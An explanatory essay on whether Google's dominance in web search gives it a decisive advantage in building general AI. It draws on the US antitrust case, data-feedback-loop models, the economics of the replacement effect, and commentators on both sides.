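# Whether dominance in web search gives one company a decisive advantage in building general AI

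## Search dominance, the inputs to AI, and three claims that are often confused

Google, the main subsidiary of Alphabet, runs the search engine that answers about nine in ten web searches in the United States. It also develops Gemini, a family of frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Economists, antitrust lawyers and people who study the risks of AI have asked whether Google's search business gives it an advantage in AI. The advantage could be modest if, for example, search might make it easier for Google to get people to try its chatbot. It could also be very large if search helped Google build general AI so far ahead of its rivals that none could catch up.

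### How a general search engine works

A general search engine answers any kind of query from an index of the whole web, unlike a site that searches only flights or job adverts. Google's guide for website owners divides search into crawling, indexing and serving results.

Crawling means finding web pages and downloading them. There is no central register of the web, so automated programs discover most pages by following links from pages they have already found. Google's crawler, Googlebot, uses an algorithm to choose which sites to visit, how often, and how many pages to fetch from each. It also runs each page's code in a recent version of the Chrome browser, because many sites load their text only when the code runs. Crawlers miss some pages because site owners bar them or require a login.

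Google's software then indexes the pages. It analyses the text, images and video on each page, groups pages that are near-copies of one another, and picks the most representative page from each group. It also notes details such as the page's language and the country the content concerns. It stores the results in the search index, a database spread over thousands of computers, but leaves out many pages.

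When someone types a query, the software looks up matching pages in the index and ranks them using hundreds of factors, including location, so a search for bicycle repair shops gives different results in Paris and Hong Kong. Google began with an idea about ranking. In late 1995 Larry Page, then a doctoral student at Stanford, started collecting the links between web pages without knowing what to do with them. Some 10,000 pages linked to Stanford's home page, but there was room to show only ten. Page recalled in an interview on the Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page* that ranking pages by their links put universities in the order anyone would expect, which suggested using the method for search.

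Besides links, search engines learn from click-and-query data, the records of what users searched for and what they did with the results. If most people who type a certain phrase skip the top result and click the fourth, the order is probably wrong. In *United States v. Google LLC*, the US antitrust case over search, Judge Mehta (2025) found that Google uses such data at every stage, from crawling to ranking. Any engine with a fair number of users soon collects enough clicks on a common query. Long-tail queries are each rare but together make up a large share of searches, and an engine needs a great many users to receive the same one twice.

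Search is free to users and funded by advertisers. Google started selling text adverts tied to search keywords in 2000. A query can set off an auction in which advertisers compete to appear alongside the results. Google keeps this auction separate from the ranking of results and accepts no payment for ranking. Fortune (2025) reports that Page put search advertising revenue at $80 million a year in 2000. In 2024 it was just under $200 billion.

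### What Google's dominance consists of

The US Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google in October 2020 under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the federal law against monopolisation. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken that law. He found that Google handled about 90% of US search queries and received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices.

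Those figures are less independent than they look, because the ratios follow from the market shares. A 90% share leaves 10% for everyone else, which is a ratio of nine to one, and a ratio of 19 to one is equivalent to a 95% share. Small changes in share also change the ratio a lot. StatCounter, a firm that tracks web traffic, gives Google about 84% of US searches and Bing 10.5%, according to Search Engine Journal, which makes Google's lead over all its rivals together a little more than five to one. Worldwide, StatCounter puts Google's share at 90%. Google is dominant on either figure, but the claim that it has "nine times the data" depends on a few percentage points of market share.

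The central issue in the case was default placement, where a device or browser uses a service unless the user changes the setting. Google paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars for it, under contracts that kept rival search engines out of the same slots. Users make roughly half of all US search queries in places covered by the contracts that the government challenged.

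Mehta traced how this reinforces itself. Default placement brings in queries. More queries mean more advertising auctions and so more revenue, some of which pays for the next round of default contracts. More queries also produce more data on users' behaviour, which improves the results and attracts more users. Economists call this second cycle a data feedback loop, and much of the debate about AI is about whether AI has a similar one.

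How Google came to dominate search affects what that dominance is worth elsewhere. Google argued in court that it already had 80% of queries before the period in which its contracts were unlawful, and that it had earned them through its technology. Mehta accepted a good deal of this, crediting Google with hiring thousands of highly skilled engineers and building the best search engine in the industry. He also noted that Microsoft, which owns Bing, had missed the shift to mobile phones. But he still found that the contracts contributed significantly to maintaining the monopoly. The same talent might carry over into AI if engineering explains most of Google's position, whereas money and reach would carry over if the contracts explain most of it. The court did not have to decide how much was due to each, and its 2025 remedies restrict exclusive contracts and make Google share some data but do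 not break up the search business.

### How companies build a frontier model

Mehta had to learn how AI models work in order to rule on those remedies. His full opinion, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), contains a primer he assembled from the testimony of expert witnesses and company executives.

A large language model predicts the next token, a short word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Given "Once upon a time, there was a", it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, developers expose an untrained model to enormous amounts of text, most of it from public web pages, and adjust the parameters so that its predictions reflect what the text contains. They first remove duplicates,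 spam and other junk, since quality matters as well as quantity. Google takes pre-training text for Gemini from pages that its crawler has collected, which is the most direct link between its search and AI businesses. Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned a lot about language and the world but has not yet been shaped into a product.

In post-training, developers train the base model further on data chosen for the abilities they want, such as good code or questions with good answers. They can post-train one base model for many tasks at once and use it as the starting point for several products.

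Some weaknesses remain after both stages. The model has no information about events after its training data ends, and retraining it on newer data is expensive and takes weeks or months. It reproduces often-repeated facts reasonably well but obscure ones badly. When it lacks a fact, it may produce a plausible falsehood, called a hallucination.

The usual remedy is grounding, which means giving the model retrieved documents, often search results, to base its answer on. A chatbot that does this well can tell a user what happened this morning. The software turns the user's question into a search query, sends it to a search engine, and gives the model the question along with the pages that come back. For Gemini, Google uses an internal system called FastSearch, which is faster than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are lower in quality.

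Search can therefore help an AI company at two points. Pages and user data may be used in training, where they could change what the model is able to do. Search results may also be used when the model answers a question, which makes the product more accurate without changing the model. A very good index will improve a chatbot's answer about yesterday's election, but using the index this way will not make the model better at proving theorems. People who say that Google's search engine "improves its AI" often confuse these two uses, and evidence that search helps with answers is only weak evidence that it helps with training.

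Besides data, a company needs chips, money, skilled people and users to build a frontier model. Training requires large numbers of specialised processors. Google designs its own, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), while many competitors buy theirs from Nvidia. Money is needed for the chips, buildings and electricity. Skilled researchers decide what to train and how, but rivals can use their ideas too. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, in 2017, and Google's rivals now use it. Users bring revenue and show developers where a product fails.

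Of these inputs, a search business directly produces data, users and a lot of money. It helps with chips and staff mostly by providing money to pay for them, and companies with other sources of money can pay for them too. Mehta found in 2025 that generative AI companies had access to plenty of capital.

### Where the question came from

The idea that search leads to AI is almost as old as Google. "Artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google," Larry Page said in an October 2000 interview, since put online by the Academy of Achievement. Google then had about a quarter of the search market, according to Fortune. Page reasoned that a perfect search engine would understand everything on the web and exactly what the user wanted. It could then answer almost any question, because almost everything is on the web, and a machine that could do that would be an AI. He added that Google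 was nowhere near this and could only get closer by increments.

Page returned to the theme in May 2002, while answering questions after a speech at Stanford. According to a book passage on O'Reilly's site, he said that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete", a term computer scientists use for problems as hard as building a full artificial intelligence. In both remarks Page described AI as the goal of search, but he did not claim that having the most users would get Google there first.

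In October 2005, when Google was scanning whole libraries of books and publishers were suing over it, some Google engineers invited the historian George Dyson to visit. In *Turing's Cathedral*, Dyson (2005) reports that after his talk one of his hosts explained that the company was not scanning the books for people, but "to be read by an AI". This was one unnamed employee's comment in conversation. It shows that the idea was circulating among the engineers, though later writers have sometimes treated it as Google's secret plan. The introduction published with the essay already raises the political worry that a single corporation might come to own the world's knowledge.

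The question became practical after OpenAI, then a research company little known to the public, released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. No witness at the trial over Google's liability testified that such products posed a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing focused on them. The US District Court for the District of Columbia said the remedies phase was as much about keeping Google's dominance from spreading into generative AI as about competition in search.

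### Three claims, and what each would take to show

"Google's dominance helps it in AI" can mean at least three things, each much stronger than the one before.

The mildest claim is that search dominance helps a company sell AI products. A company that controls a browser, a phone operating system and a search page can put its chatbot in front of people who weren't looking for one. Researchers can test this claim with usage and revenue figures. It could be true even if the company's models are mediocre or belong to another company. Microsoft, for example, has Windows, the Edge browser and Bing, and has licensed models from OpenAI for Bing and its Copilot assistant.

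A stronger claim is that dominance in search helps a company build the best models. Sales figures can't establish this. Supporting it requires comparisons of what the models can do, and some reason to think that search made the difference, rather than good researchers or a lucky bet. The main proposed link between selling AI products and building better models is a data feedback loop, in which more users produce more data, which improves the model. This requires user data to improve the model's general abilities, not just the product's tone or its knowledge of local restaurants.

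The strongest claim is that dominance could yield a decisive strategic advantage. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". The book considers whether the first project to build a machine far more capable than people might gain such an advantage. For a company, it would mean a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals, including governments, whatever they did. A monopoly falls far short of that. Google has held most of the US search market for well over a decade, and a federal judge could still order it to hand data to its competitors.

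General AI means a system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, at least as well as a competent person, without its makers rebuilding it for each task. Researchers disagree about exactly where that line falls. The first company to build such a system would have a decisive advantage only if it could keep widening its lead faster than others could close it by copying its methods, hiring away its staff, outspending it or getting a government to step in. A company could have the best model for a few months without gaining that advantage.

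There are three positions in this debate. The first is that a dominant search company is best placed to build general AI, because it already has, or can buy, everything the work requires. The second is that such a company is overrated as an AI lab, because its rivals can get the same inputs elsewhere and its search profits give it reasons to move slowly. The third is that control of defaults, data and search results gives the company power over the whole AI market, regardless of how good its own models are.

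## The case that a dominant search company is best placed to build general AI

People who think a dominant search company is best placed to build general AI usually start by listing what Google owns. The longest list is in *Long Google*, an essay John Loeber wrote in mid-2025, when he had just put 10% of his net worth into Google's stock. Google's executives make much the same case and have more money at stake. But Loeber's essay sets out steps in the argument that shorter versions skip, including a few that count against its conclusion.

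### What the company owns

Google has been copying the web for 25 years. It owns YouTube, the largest collection of video, and by 2019 it had scanned some 40 million books. It also has records of what people search for and click on, which no crawler could collect. *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now 'fully awake'* (Bergen and Purnell, 2025) called all this a "data goldmine" and noted that Google often keeps the data to itself. Exclusivity matters at least as much as volume, because rivals can crawl most public pages too.

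Search also pays for computing power. Loeber put Google's operating profit at about $110 billion a year. Google could spend that on AI without first persuading outside investors, which OpenAI and Anthropic have to do.

Google began designing its TPU chips more than a decade ago to produce search results faster, according to Bergen and Purnell, and later adapted them to complex AI work. In this case, search dominance produced something useful for AI by giving engineers an enormous computing problem to solve, and search data had little to do with it.

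Google also has the world's most visited website and most widely used browser and phone operating system, so a new Gemini feature can reach billions of people. As for staff, Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI lab, Google DeepMind, rates its researchers "better than anywhere else in the world by a long way". In the same interview, described in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said that about 90% of the modern AI industry rests on work by Google's two original research groups. Hassabis is not a neutral judge of his own lab, but the transformer did come from one of those groups.

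These assets had not put Google far ahead when Loeber wrote, and the lead was changing hands every few months. Loeber argues that the big labs have not yet used up the data, money and chips within their reach, so for now their results depend on how well they use what they have. Loeber expects them to reach those limits eventually, and then "where other firms top out, Google can keep pushing". As a precedent, Loeber cites Mistral and Cohere, two smaller labs that once looked competitive but could not keep up with better-funded ones. The prediction holds only if rivals run out of resources while extra resources are still making models better.

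### Why the assets have to work together

Other companies have many assets too. Microsoft has large profits, a cloud business and software on most office computers, and Meta has billions of users. If Google's assets don't strengthen one another, Google is one strong contender among several, and a rival could beat it by being better at whichever input turns out to matter most.

The case that Google is best placed depends on each asset making the others more valuable. In outline, the argument is that search profits pay for chips, and because Google designs the chips itself, it can afford to run a good model for billions of people. Engineers learn from that use where the model fails, and the improved model keeps people coming back to Google, where advertisers pay to reach them. Hassabis has described DeepMind as a "nuclear power plant" plugged into Search, YouTube and Chrome. That describes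 how DeepMind improves the products, but the argument also requires the products to supply DeepMind with money and usage data.

Google's history shows that owning the right assets isn't enough; a company also has to combine them. Until 2023 it had two leading AI groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, that worked separately. Hassabis told Fortune that even Google did not have enough computing power for two frontier projects, and that this was a reason for merging the groups. Loeber lists similar problems: several teams own parts of the same product, internal rivalries get in the way, and managers worry about harming search. He thinks a determined chief executive could fix these. If he is wrong, Google has every asset but can't combine them effectively.

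Loeber's essay has surprisingly little about how users improve Google's models. In a footnote, he says that Google's AI products should improve each time someone uses them, because Google gets more data, and that a satisfied user will come back out of habit. Only the data would improve the model, since habit just helps Google sell whatever model it has.

Much of the rest of the essay is also about selling. Loeber describes three parts of winning the race: distribution, control of every layer from chips to users, and services that Google could offer directly, such as booking a hotel without sending users to a booking site. These are better reasons to expect Google to profit from general AI than to build it first. In another footnote, Loeber calls Microsoft a dark horse that could build world-class AI "overnight", which seems inconsistent with the idea that search makes the difference.

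### Earlier forecasts that Google would lead

The belief that nobody could keep up with Google predates ChatGPT and helped shape OpenAI. In September 2017 two of OpenAI's founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to their main backer, Elon Musk, that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is another name for general AI). The message, which later became public, is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

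The same archive contains an early version of the "best placed" argument. On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company, Tesla, wrote that OpenAI could not reach the scale to compete seriously with Google. Alphabet, with some $20 billion in net income, could easily afford DeepMind, which had cost about $250 million to run in 2016, excluding computing costs. Google also had TPUs and, by Karpathy's estimate, produced about a third of all AI research. He suspected that computing power would be necessary for general AI and possibly sufficient. He argued that new algorithms would not make a small lab competitive, because Google could copy them from published papers almost at once and run them at a larger scale.

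Musk agreed, telling OpenAI's leaders that day that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". That December, he put the probability of OpenAI being relevant at 0% in an email published by Tech Emails, an archive of messages from court cases. But the economists Vipra and Korinek (2023) found in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that OpenAI was the clear market leader by the middle of 2023.

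Karpathy and Musk were right that the work would be expensive. OpenAI's founders had concluded in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, according to OpenAI (2024). But Karpathy and Musk were wrong about where the money could come from. Karpathy thought only Tesla's car sales might provide capital on Google's scale within a decade, and Microsoft later invested $10 billion in OpenAI. He was also right about copying, but OpenAI could copy from Google too, and did so when it used Google's transformer.

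Confidence in Google returned in 2025. In February its co-founder Sergey Brin told staff in a memo that they had "all the ingredients to win this race", Fortune reported. Commenters on AI forums were making the same case, arguing that Google had the most money and data and did not have to wait for Nvidia's chips. The press came to share this view in November, after the release of Gemini 3. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who used to work at Google, said "My guess is Google will win" in Business Insider's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton says Google is 'beginning to overtake' OpenAI*, citing the company's own hardware among other reasons.

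It is hard to know how much weight to give this. A columnist at The Information recalled that Gemini had "looked like a disaster" as recently as the spring of 2024. Google already had the search engine, the profits, the chips and the users then. Those assets had hardly changed, so people seem to have based their opinions much more on the latest model release.

Betting markets give more precise forecasts, but on a narrower question. On Polymarket, where a contract's price works as a probability, bettors in early January 2025 gave Google a 36% chance of having the best AI model at the end of that year and OpenAI 33%. Google's price eventually reached 99.9%, according to PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?*, and bets on it paid off. But the rules, listed by the market tracker Struct, defined "best" as the top score at noon on 31 December on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard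 based on users' votes between pairs of answers, so a company could win by leading by a few points on a single day.

The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reports that bettors gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March 2026 and a 65% chance at the end of June. Those odds are good, but they fall over time, whereas a self-reinforcing lead should become more secure. In April 2026 Brin wrote to DeepMind's staff again. His memo, which penchan.co quotes from press reports, said they had to "urgently close the gap on agentic execution", meaning models' ability to carry out long tasks on their own.

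### The data feedback loop

Economists have two main reasons for thinking that one firm might end up with most of the AI market. Vipra and Korinek stress costs. Training a frontier model is very expensive and running it for one more customer is cheap, so the market tends towards a natural monopoly, in which one producer can serve everyone at a lower cost than several could. This implies that there will be few winners, but not that a search company will be among them. The second reason, the data feedback loop, favours whichever firm already has the users.

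Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, model the loop with two firms that take turns investing in quality. If firm 1's product is better than firm 2's by an amount Δ, firm 1 gets a share of (1 + Δ)/2 of the users. Equal products split the market, and a lead of one full point takes all of it. To raise its quality by x, a firm pays

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D),

where D is its share of users in the previous round. The number γ measures how hard it is for anyone to improve. The number α measures how much user data helps. A firm that had every user pays only the first term, while a firm that had none pays an extra αx.

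If α is above zero and the game goes on long enough, the market tips from almost any starting point, meaning one firm ends up with all or nearly all of the users. A small lead brings data, which makes the next improvement cheaper, which widens the lead. The firms go on sharing the market only if the starting gap between them falls within a range provably narrower than 2/(1 + α/2γ)^(T/2), where T is the number of rounds. With α = 0.4, γ = 1 and 30 rounds, this limit is about 0.13, out of a possible range of 2. Hiring away the leader's engineers doesn't help the losing firm much, because the user data stays behind.

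The loser then gives up, because the leader can match any improvement at a lower cost. That leaves the leader with little reason to keep improving, and in the basic version of the model it can stop investing altogether. This helps the case for Google less, because a decisive strategic advantage would require a lead that keeps growing, and the loop gives the leader only a lasting monopoly.

The result also depends on quality having no upper limit. Otherwise, the leader would slow down as it neared the limit, and the other firm could catch up. And it depends on the leader keeping its data private. When both firms can use everyone's data, α is in effect zero and the force behind the tipping disappears, so Prüfer and Schottmüller recommend considering compulsory data sharing.

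### A worked example

It is easier to see how much the strength of the effect matters in a simpler model, which keeps the rule for market shares but drops the investment decisions. Suppose that quality rises with the logarithm of data, so that each doubling of data adds the same amount, and that a firm's data is its share of users in the last round. The quality gap between the firms is then

Δ = k × ln(firm 1's share ÷ firm 2's share),

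where k is the strength of the data effect. Take k = 0.8 as a strong effect and k = 0.2 as a weak one. Firm 1's share develops as follows.

| Round | Strong effect, starting at 60% | Weak effect, starting at 60% | Weak effect, starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| 1 | 66% | 54% | 72% |
| 2 | 77% | 52% | 59% |
| 3 | 98% | 51% | 54% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% | 52% |

With the strong effect, a modest lead becomes a monopoly in four rounds. With the weak effect even a 90% share, about what Google has in search, drains away. More data still makes the product better in the weak version, just not by enough to hold on to the users who supplied the data. The dividing line is k = 0.5. Near an even split, a lead of one percentage point becomes 2k points in the next round, so it grows if k is above one half and shrinks if k is below. (A firm starting above roughly 99% would keep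 the market even with the weak effect, since its rival would have almost no data at all.)

If firm 1 starts with 90% of the market but firm 2 has a better algorithm, worth 0.3 points of quality whatever data it has, the outcome depends on the size of the data effect. With the strong effect, firm 1 still takes the whole market, and users are stuck with the worse algorithm. With the weak effect, firm 1's share falls to about 23%. Few people would dispute that user data improves AI models, but the argument also needs that improvement to be large compared with everything else that makes one model better than another.

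### When less data is enough

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) similarly split a product's value into a part that doesn't depend on customer data and a part that grows as the firm learns from its customers. In their model, one firm serves the whole market in each round. A newcomer with less data can win the market if it learns faster, or if it keeps learning after the incumbent's learning has levelled off. It then has more to gain from each new customer and can afford to charge less at the start. If both products are free, however, the newcomer can't undercut on price, and in the simplest version of the model people choose whichever product is better today.

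Hagiu and Wright also distinguish two kinds of learning. A traffic map learns across users, since one driver's journey improves the map for everyone. A smart thermostat learns within users. It gets better at heating one person's home, which makes that person reluctant to switch but doesn't attract the neighbours. A product that does both is the hardest to dislodge, and they think Google search is probably an example, even though trying Bing costs nothing. A chatbot that remembers its user's habits clearly learns within users. It is harder to say whether it also learns across users, and whether what it learns that way makes it more capable in general.

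In *Is knowledge power?*, a later article for general readers, Hagiu and Wright explain why a data lead may not last. The first batch of data may supply most of the benefit, the data may go out of date, or rivals may find a substitute or copy the improved product. The first problem largely doesn't apply to search because of its long tail of rare queries. Their general view, stated in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, is that people "grossly overestimate the advantage that data confers".

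Google's dominance is in search, so the argument also requires that its advantage carry over to AI. Prüfer and Schottmüller call two markets connected if user data from one reduces the cost of improving a product in the other. A firm that dominates the first market can then enter the second and come to dominate it too, and perhaps a third, which they call a domino effect. But data doesn't always carry over, even between businesses that look similar. Hagiu and Wright mention x.ai, a start-up whose software arranged meetings by email. Its founder said in 2015 that Google had no useful data for this, even though it ran Gmail and Google Calendar, because none of its records showed a person negotiating with a software agent. He was talking about a possible competitor and may have exaggerated, but the gap was real, since Google's records showed people writing to other people.

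### What has to be true

The "best placed" argument therefore needs all of the following, and most statements of it defend only one or two.

1. Search and AI are connected markets. Google's search data must make models more capable in general, beyond its use in grounding, and rivals must be unable to get an equally good substitute.
2. Computing power limits progress, and search profits buy more of it than rivals can get from investors, cloud companies or their own customers.
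3. Google's reach makes people use its models, and their use improves those models for everyone.
4. The improvement from extra data and computing power is large compared with the effect of a better idea, and it doesn't level off before rivals catch up.
5. Rivals can't get most of the benefit by copying the finished product or hiring the people who made it.
6. Google can make its parts work together, and will do so even when a better AI product threatens the search profits that pay for it.

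## The case that a dominant search company is overrated as an AI lab

Sceptics mostly question the last of those conditions, that Google will press ahead with AI even when it threatens search. Few dispute what Google owns. In *Nothing is on Fire at Google*, Pedro Dias (2026) accepts the whole list of assets but still thinks Google's chances of leading in AI are slim. Dias has worked in search for 20 years and had bet on Google for much of that time, so this was a change of mind. He writes that "an inventory tells you what a company can do", which leaves open what it will choose to do.

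Dias argues that Google lacks the motivation to build the product most likely to displace its search business. He doesn't expect Google to collapse, and thinks the motivation is missing because the search business still works. He means an assistant that does a whole job, such as writing code, comparing contracts or booking a trip, without the user seeing a results page or clicking an advert. He thinks Google is further behind on such assistants than anywhere else in AI, and doubts that this is a coincidence.

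He also reports the best evidence against his argument. Comscore, a firm that measures internet use, found that Gemini's share of the prompts its US panel typed into AI assistants rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Google would be unlikely to get that result if it didn't want an assistant to succeed.

Dias argues that Google is reluctant to release products that could threaten search, but a better model, such as one that proves theorems, doesn't by itself take clicks away from search. To explain why this reluctance would lead to weaker models, he relies on the shortage of chips. A chip that Google rents to Anthropic brings in revenue this quarter, while the return on a chip it uses to train Gemini is uncertain, and he thinks a company that is already making plenty of money will choose the rental income. That may be right, but it would apply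 to any cloud company that also trains models, whether or not it had a search engine.

### Where the adverts go

In 2016, six years before ChatGPT, Ben Thompson described the conflict between answers and adverts in *Google and the Limits of Strategy*, an article about Google's voice assistant in his technology newsletter, Stratechery. He began with the "I'm Feeling Lucky" button on Google's home page, which takes the user straight to the top result. Google made no money from those searches. Advertisers compete for the user's click, and a user who gets the right answer at once has nothing left to choose. Thompson asked "where do the ads go?" because an assistant raises the same problem with every question.

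On this view, an ordinary results page makes money partly because it leaves the user some work to do, so better technology that removes the work also removes that income.

Thompson doesn't doubt Google's abilities. When he returned to the subject in Stratechery's *Google's True Moonshot* (2023), he thought the old questions were as pertinent as ever, but he also called Google "by far the company best positioned" to build an assistant people could talk to. It sells phones that could open straight into a conversation, it has fast servers all over the world, and YouTube gives it a huge stock of recorded speech. He doubted that Google would risk its existing business to build the assistant. In a later summary on Stratechery, he wrote that OpenAI would need its own advertising model to beat Google, which makes Google's adverts look more like a strength.

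The conflict may be milder than it sounds. Google has answered questions about the weather and share prices on its results page for years, and its search income kept growing. Users may also still want to buy something after they get an answer. Someone who learns which running shoes suit flat feet still has to get a pair, and shoe companies will pay to appear at that moment, though they would have less reason to if the assistant chose and bought the shoes itself. Past predictions of Google's decline have also come too early. In *"Peak Google"?*, Battelle (2014) was already replying to an article in which Thompson compared Google with IBM and Microsoft, which had once dominated computing.

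### The replacement effect

The economist Kenneth Arrow worked out the general form of this problem in 1962. If a monopolist earns profits of P and could earn P′ with a new invention, it gains only P′ − P by inventing. An outside inventor has no existing profits to lose, so it gains all of P′ if the invention is good enough to make the old method useless. Economists call this difference the replacement effect.

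Suppose a firm earns 100 a year from search, and an assistant would earn 120 a year but replace search completely. The search firm would gain only 20 from it, while a newcomer would gain the full 120. If the assistant costs 50 a year to develop and run, building it would leave the search firm with 70 a year instead of 100. The newcomer should therefore build it and the search firm should not, even if the search firm has better engineers.

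The effect shrinks relative to the prize as the prize grows. If an assistant worth 1,000 a year replaced 100 in search profits, the search firm would gain 900 and a newcomer 1,000. If the assistant were worth 10,000, they would gain 9,900 and 10,000, so the lost search profits would hardly matter. For inventions that lower costs, Arrow proved that the gap between the two rewards never exceeds the old profits, and that the ratio of the newcomer's reward to the incumbent's falls as the invention gets bigger.

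A system able to do most intellectual work would be worth far more than a search engine, so fear of losing search profits is a poor reason for a company to turn it down. The replacement effect should be strongest for products worth about as much as search. It could still slow Google's progress toward general AI if the company gets there by building a series of such products and has to justify a budget for each.

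### Why the incumbent might move first

Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent, so a monopolist that did nothing kept its old profits. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery studied the case where a rival will develop the invention if the incumbent doesn't.

Suppose that a rival with an assistant would cut the search firm's profits from 100 to 40 and earn 60 itself. If the search firm builds the assistant first and keeps the rival out, it earns 120. Building first is therefore worth 80 to the search firm, which earns 120 rather than 40, but only 60 to the rival, so the search firm should be willing to spend more. The difference of 20 arises because one seller can charge more than two competing ones, so a single firm would earn 120 while two would earn 100 between them.

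In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) summarises and then disagrees with Gilbert and Newbery's conclusion that the incumbent would patent the invention before anyone else could and would tend to keep its monopoly.

The two results join up if the rival is merely likely to build the assistant. Call the probability q. A search firm that waits can expect 100 × (1 − q) + 40 × q, or 100 − 60q. Building the assistant first gets it 120, so its gain from building is

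20 + 60q.

The gain rises from Arrow's 20 when q is zero to Gilbert and Newbery's 80 when q is one. It exceeds the rival's 60 when q is above two-thirds.

This fits Google's behaviour quite well. Until late 2022, its managers could reasonably think no rival was about to replace search. Dias says Google can sprint but "needs a fright first", which he takes as a sign of complacency. But a well-run company with the same incentives would also speed up when the threat became real. Either way, Google hurried only after a rival had proved the product, which weakens the case for expecting Google to be first.

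### What decides between the two results

The figure of 80 depends on moving first to keep the rival out. A patent does that in Gilbert and Newbery's model, but nothing similar protects an AI assistant. If the rival builds one whatever Google does, and two firms with equally good assistants earn 50 each, then Google's assistant adds only 10 to the 40 it would have earned from what was left of search. The rival's assistant adds 50, so the replacement effect returns.

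The difference in incentive disappears again if the rival's assistant would wipe out search altogether, since Google would then also go from nothing to 50. Cozzi (2007) similarly argues in *The Arrow Effect under Competitive R&D* that when many other firms are doing the research, an incumbent's own work doesn't make its product obsolete any sooner, so it has no special reason to hold back. The more of its search business would survive if Google did nothing, the weaker its reason to build a replacement.

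Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that whoever spends enough is certain to invent. In such models, an arbitrarily small lead lets the front-runner shut out its rival, according to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. Reinganum made success a matter of chance and found the opposite, with the incumbent investing less than the challenger and winning the patent less than half the time. The incumbent keeps collecting its old profits until somebody succeeds, and spending more is likely to make that happen sooner, so it has a reason to wait that the challenger lacks.

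Frontier AI looks more like Reinganum's case, since even Google's budget did not guarantee the result it wanted. Google promised its Gemini 3.5 Pro model for June 2026 and had not released it by late September. Dias cites a Bloomberg report that the model's coding fell short of Google's targets and that an attempt to fix this by changing the training data had produced disappointing results.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that the incumbent wins in their model only because the loser can't buy the patent afterwards. If firms can trade patents, the better researcher always wins the race and then sells or licenses the result. AI companies do license models, so a firm with a large distribution business can leave the research to someone else.

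Arrow's other assumption was that an innovation is a cheaper way of making the same product. An assistant is a new product that can exist alongside search, and this difference favours Google. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can then have the stronger incentive to innovate, if the new product is better than the old. A company that owns both products can stop them from undercutting each other, whereas a newcomer's assistant has to compete with a free search engine. Google can answer some queries with AI and others with a page of links, depending on which serves it better.

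Economists have not settled how competition affects innovation. Gilbert (2006) still called the question controversial in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, more than two decades after his paper with Newbery. Google is now certain to face rivals, which gives it a reason to invest in AI. But it can't keep them out and its research may fail, which gives it a reason to spend less than they do. The theory explains well why Google builds assistants at all, but it gives much less reason to expect Google to try harder than a company with no search business to protect.

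### Google+, caution and internal disputes

The arguments so far would apply even to a perfectly managed company. The sceptics also think large companies are badly suited to building general AI, whatever their incentives.

In the version of his essay that Search Engine Journal republished, Dias gives the example of Google+, the social network that Google launched in 2011 to compete with Facebook. Google already had Gmail, Android, YouTube and most people's contacts. In Dias's view, it had every advantage "except a need to win it". Google closed the consumer version in 2019.

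The failure of Google+ is only weak evidence for that explanation. A social network is useful only if a person's friends are on it, and they were already on Facebook, so Google would have struggled however badly it wanted to win. A chatbot works just as well for someone whose friends don't use it. Google+ also didn't threaten to replace search, so the replacement effect can't have held it back.

Besides the transformer, Dias cites Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where researchers built the graphical interface that other companies later sold. His main comparison is with Microsoft, which stayed rich while its search engine and AI assistant remained minor products. The large company lost in all of these cases, so they can't show how often that happens.

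Google has an understandable reason to be cautious. When Bard, its first answer to ChatGPT, got a fact wrong in its launch demonstration, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. A start-up whose chatbot makes the same mistake has much less to lose. Dias accepts that holding back a model that misses its targets may be good discipline, but says this doesn't settle whether Google would ever release an assistant that makes the results page optional.

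Internal disputes are harder to defend. Dias cites an August 2026 Reuters report that quarrels among leaders of different parts of Gemini, together with limited computing capacity, had left areas such as coding short of resources. That month Google put one executive, Koray Kavukcuoglu, in direct charge of Gemini, and Hassabis became DeepMind's chair. The reorganisation might settle the quarrels, but it wouldn't change the replacement effect.

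An old argument from the economist Kenneth Arrow favours the large company. He thought a large corporation was well placed to do risky research because it could run many projects, each small relative to its revenue, and let the successes pay for the failures. A start-up that trains one bad model may not be able to afford another. But Arrow also suspected that individual talent mattered much more than the firm as an organisation, and a search company's talented researchers can leave.

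Business spending on language models gives the sceptics some support. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that in 2025 Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to these models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. For coding, Anthropic's share was 54% and Google's was 11%. Dias points out that Menlo is one of Anthropic's largest backers, so the estimates should be treated with caution, but they would have to be far off for Google to be in first place.

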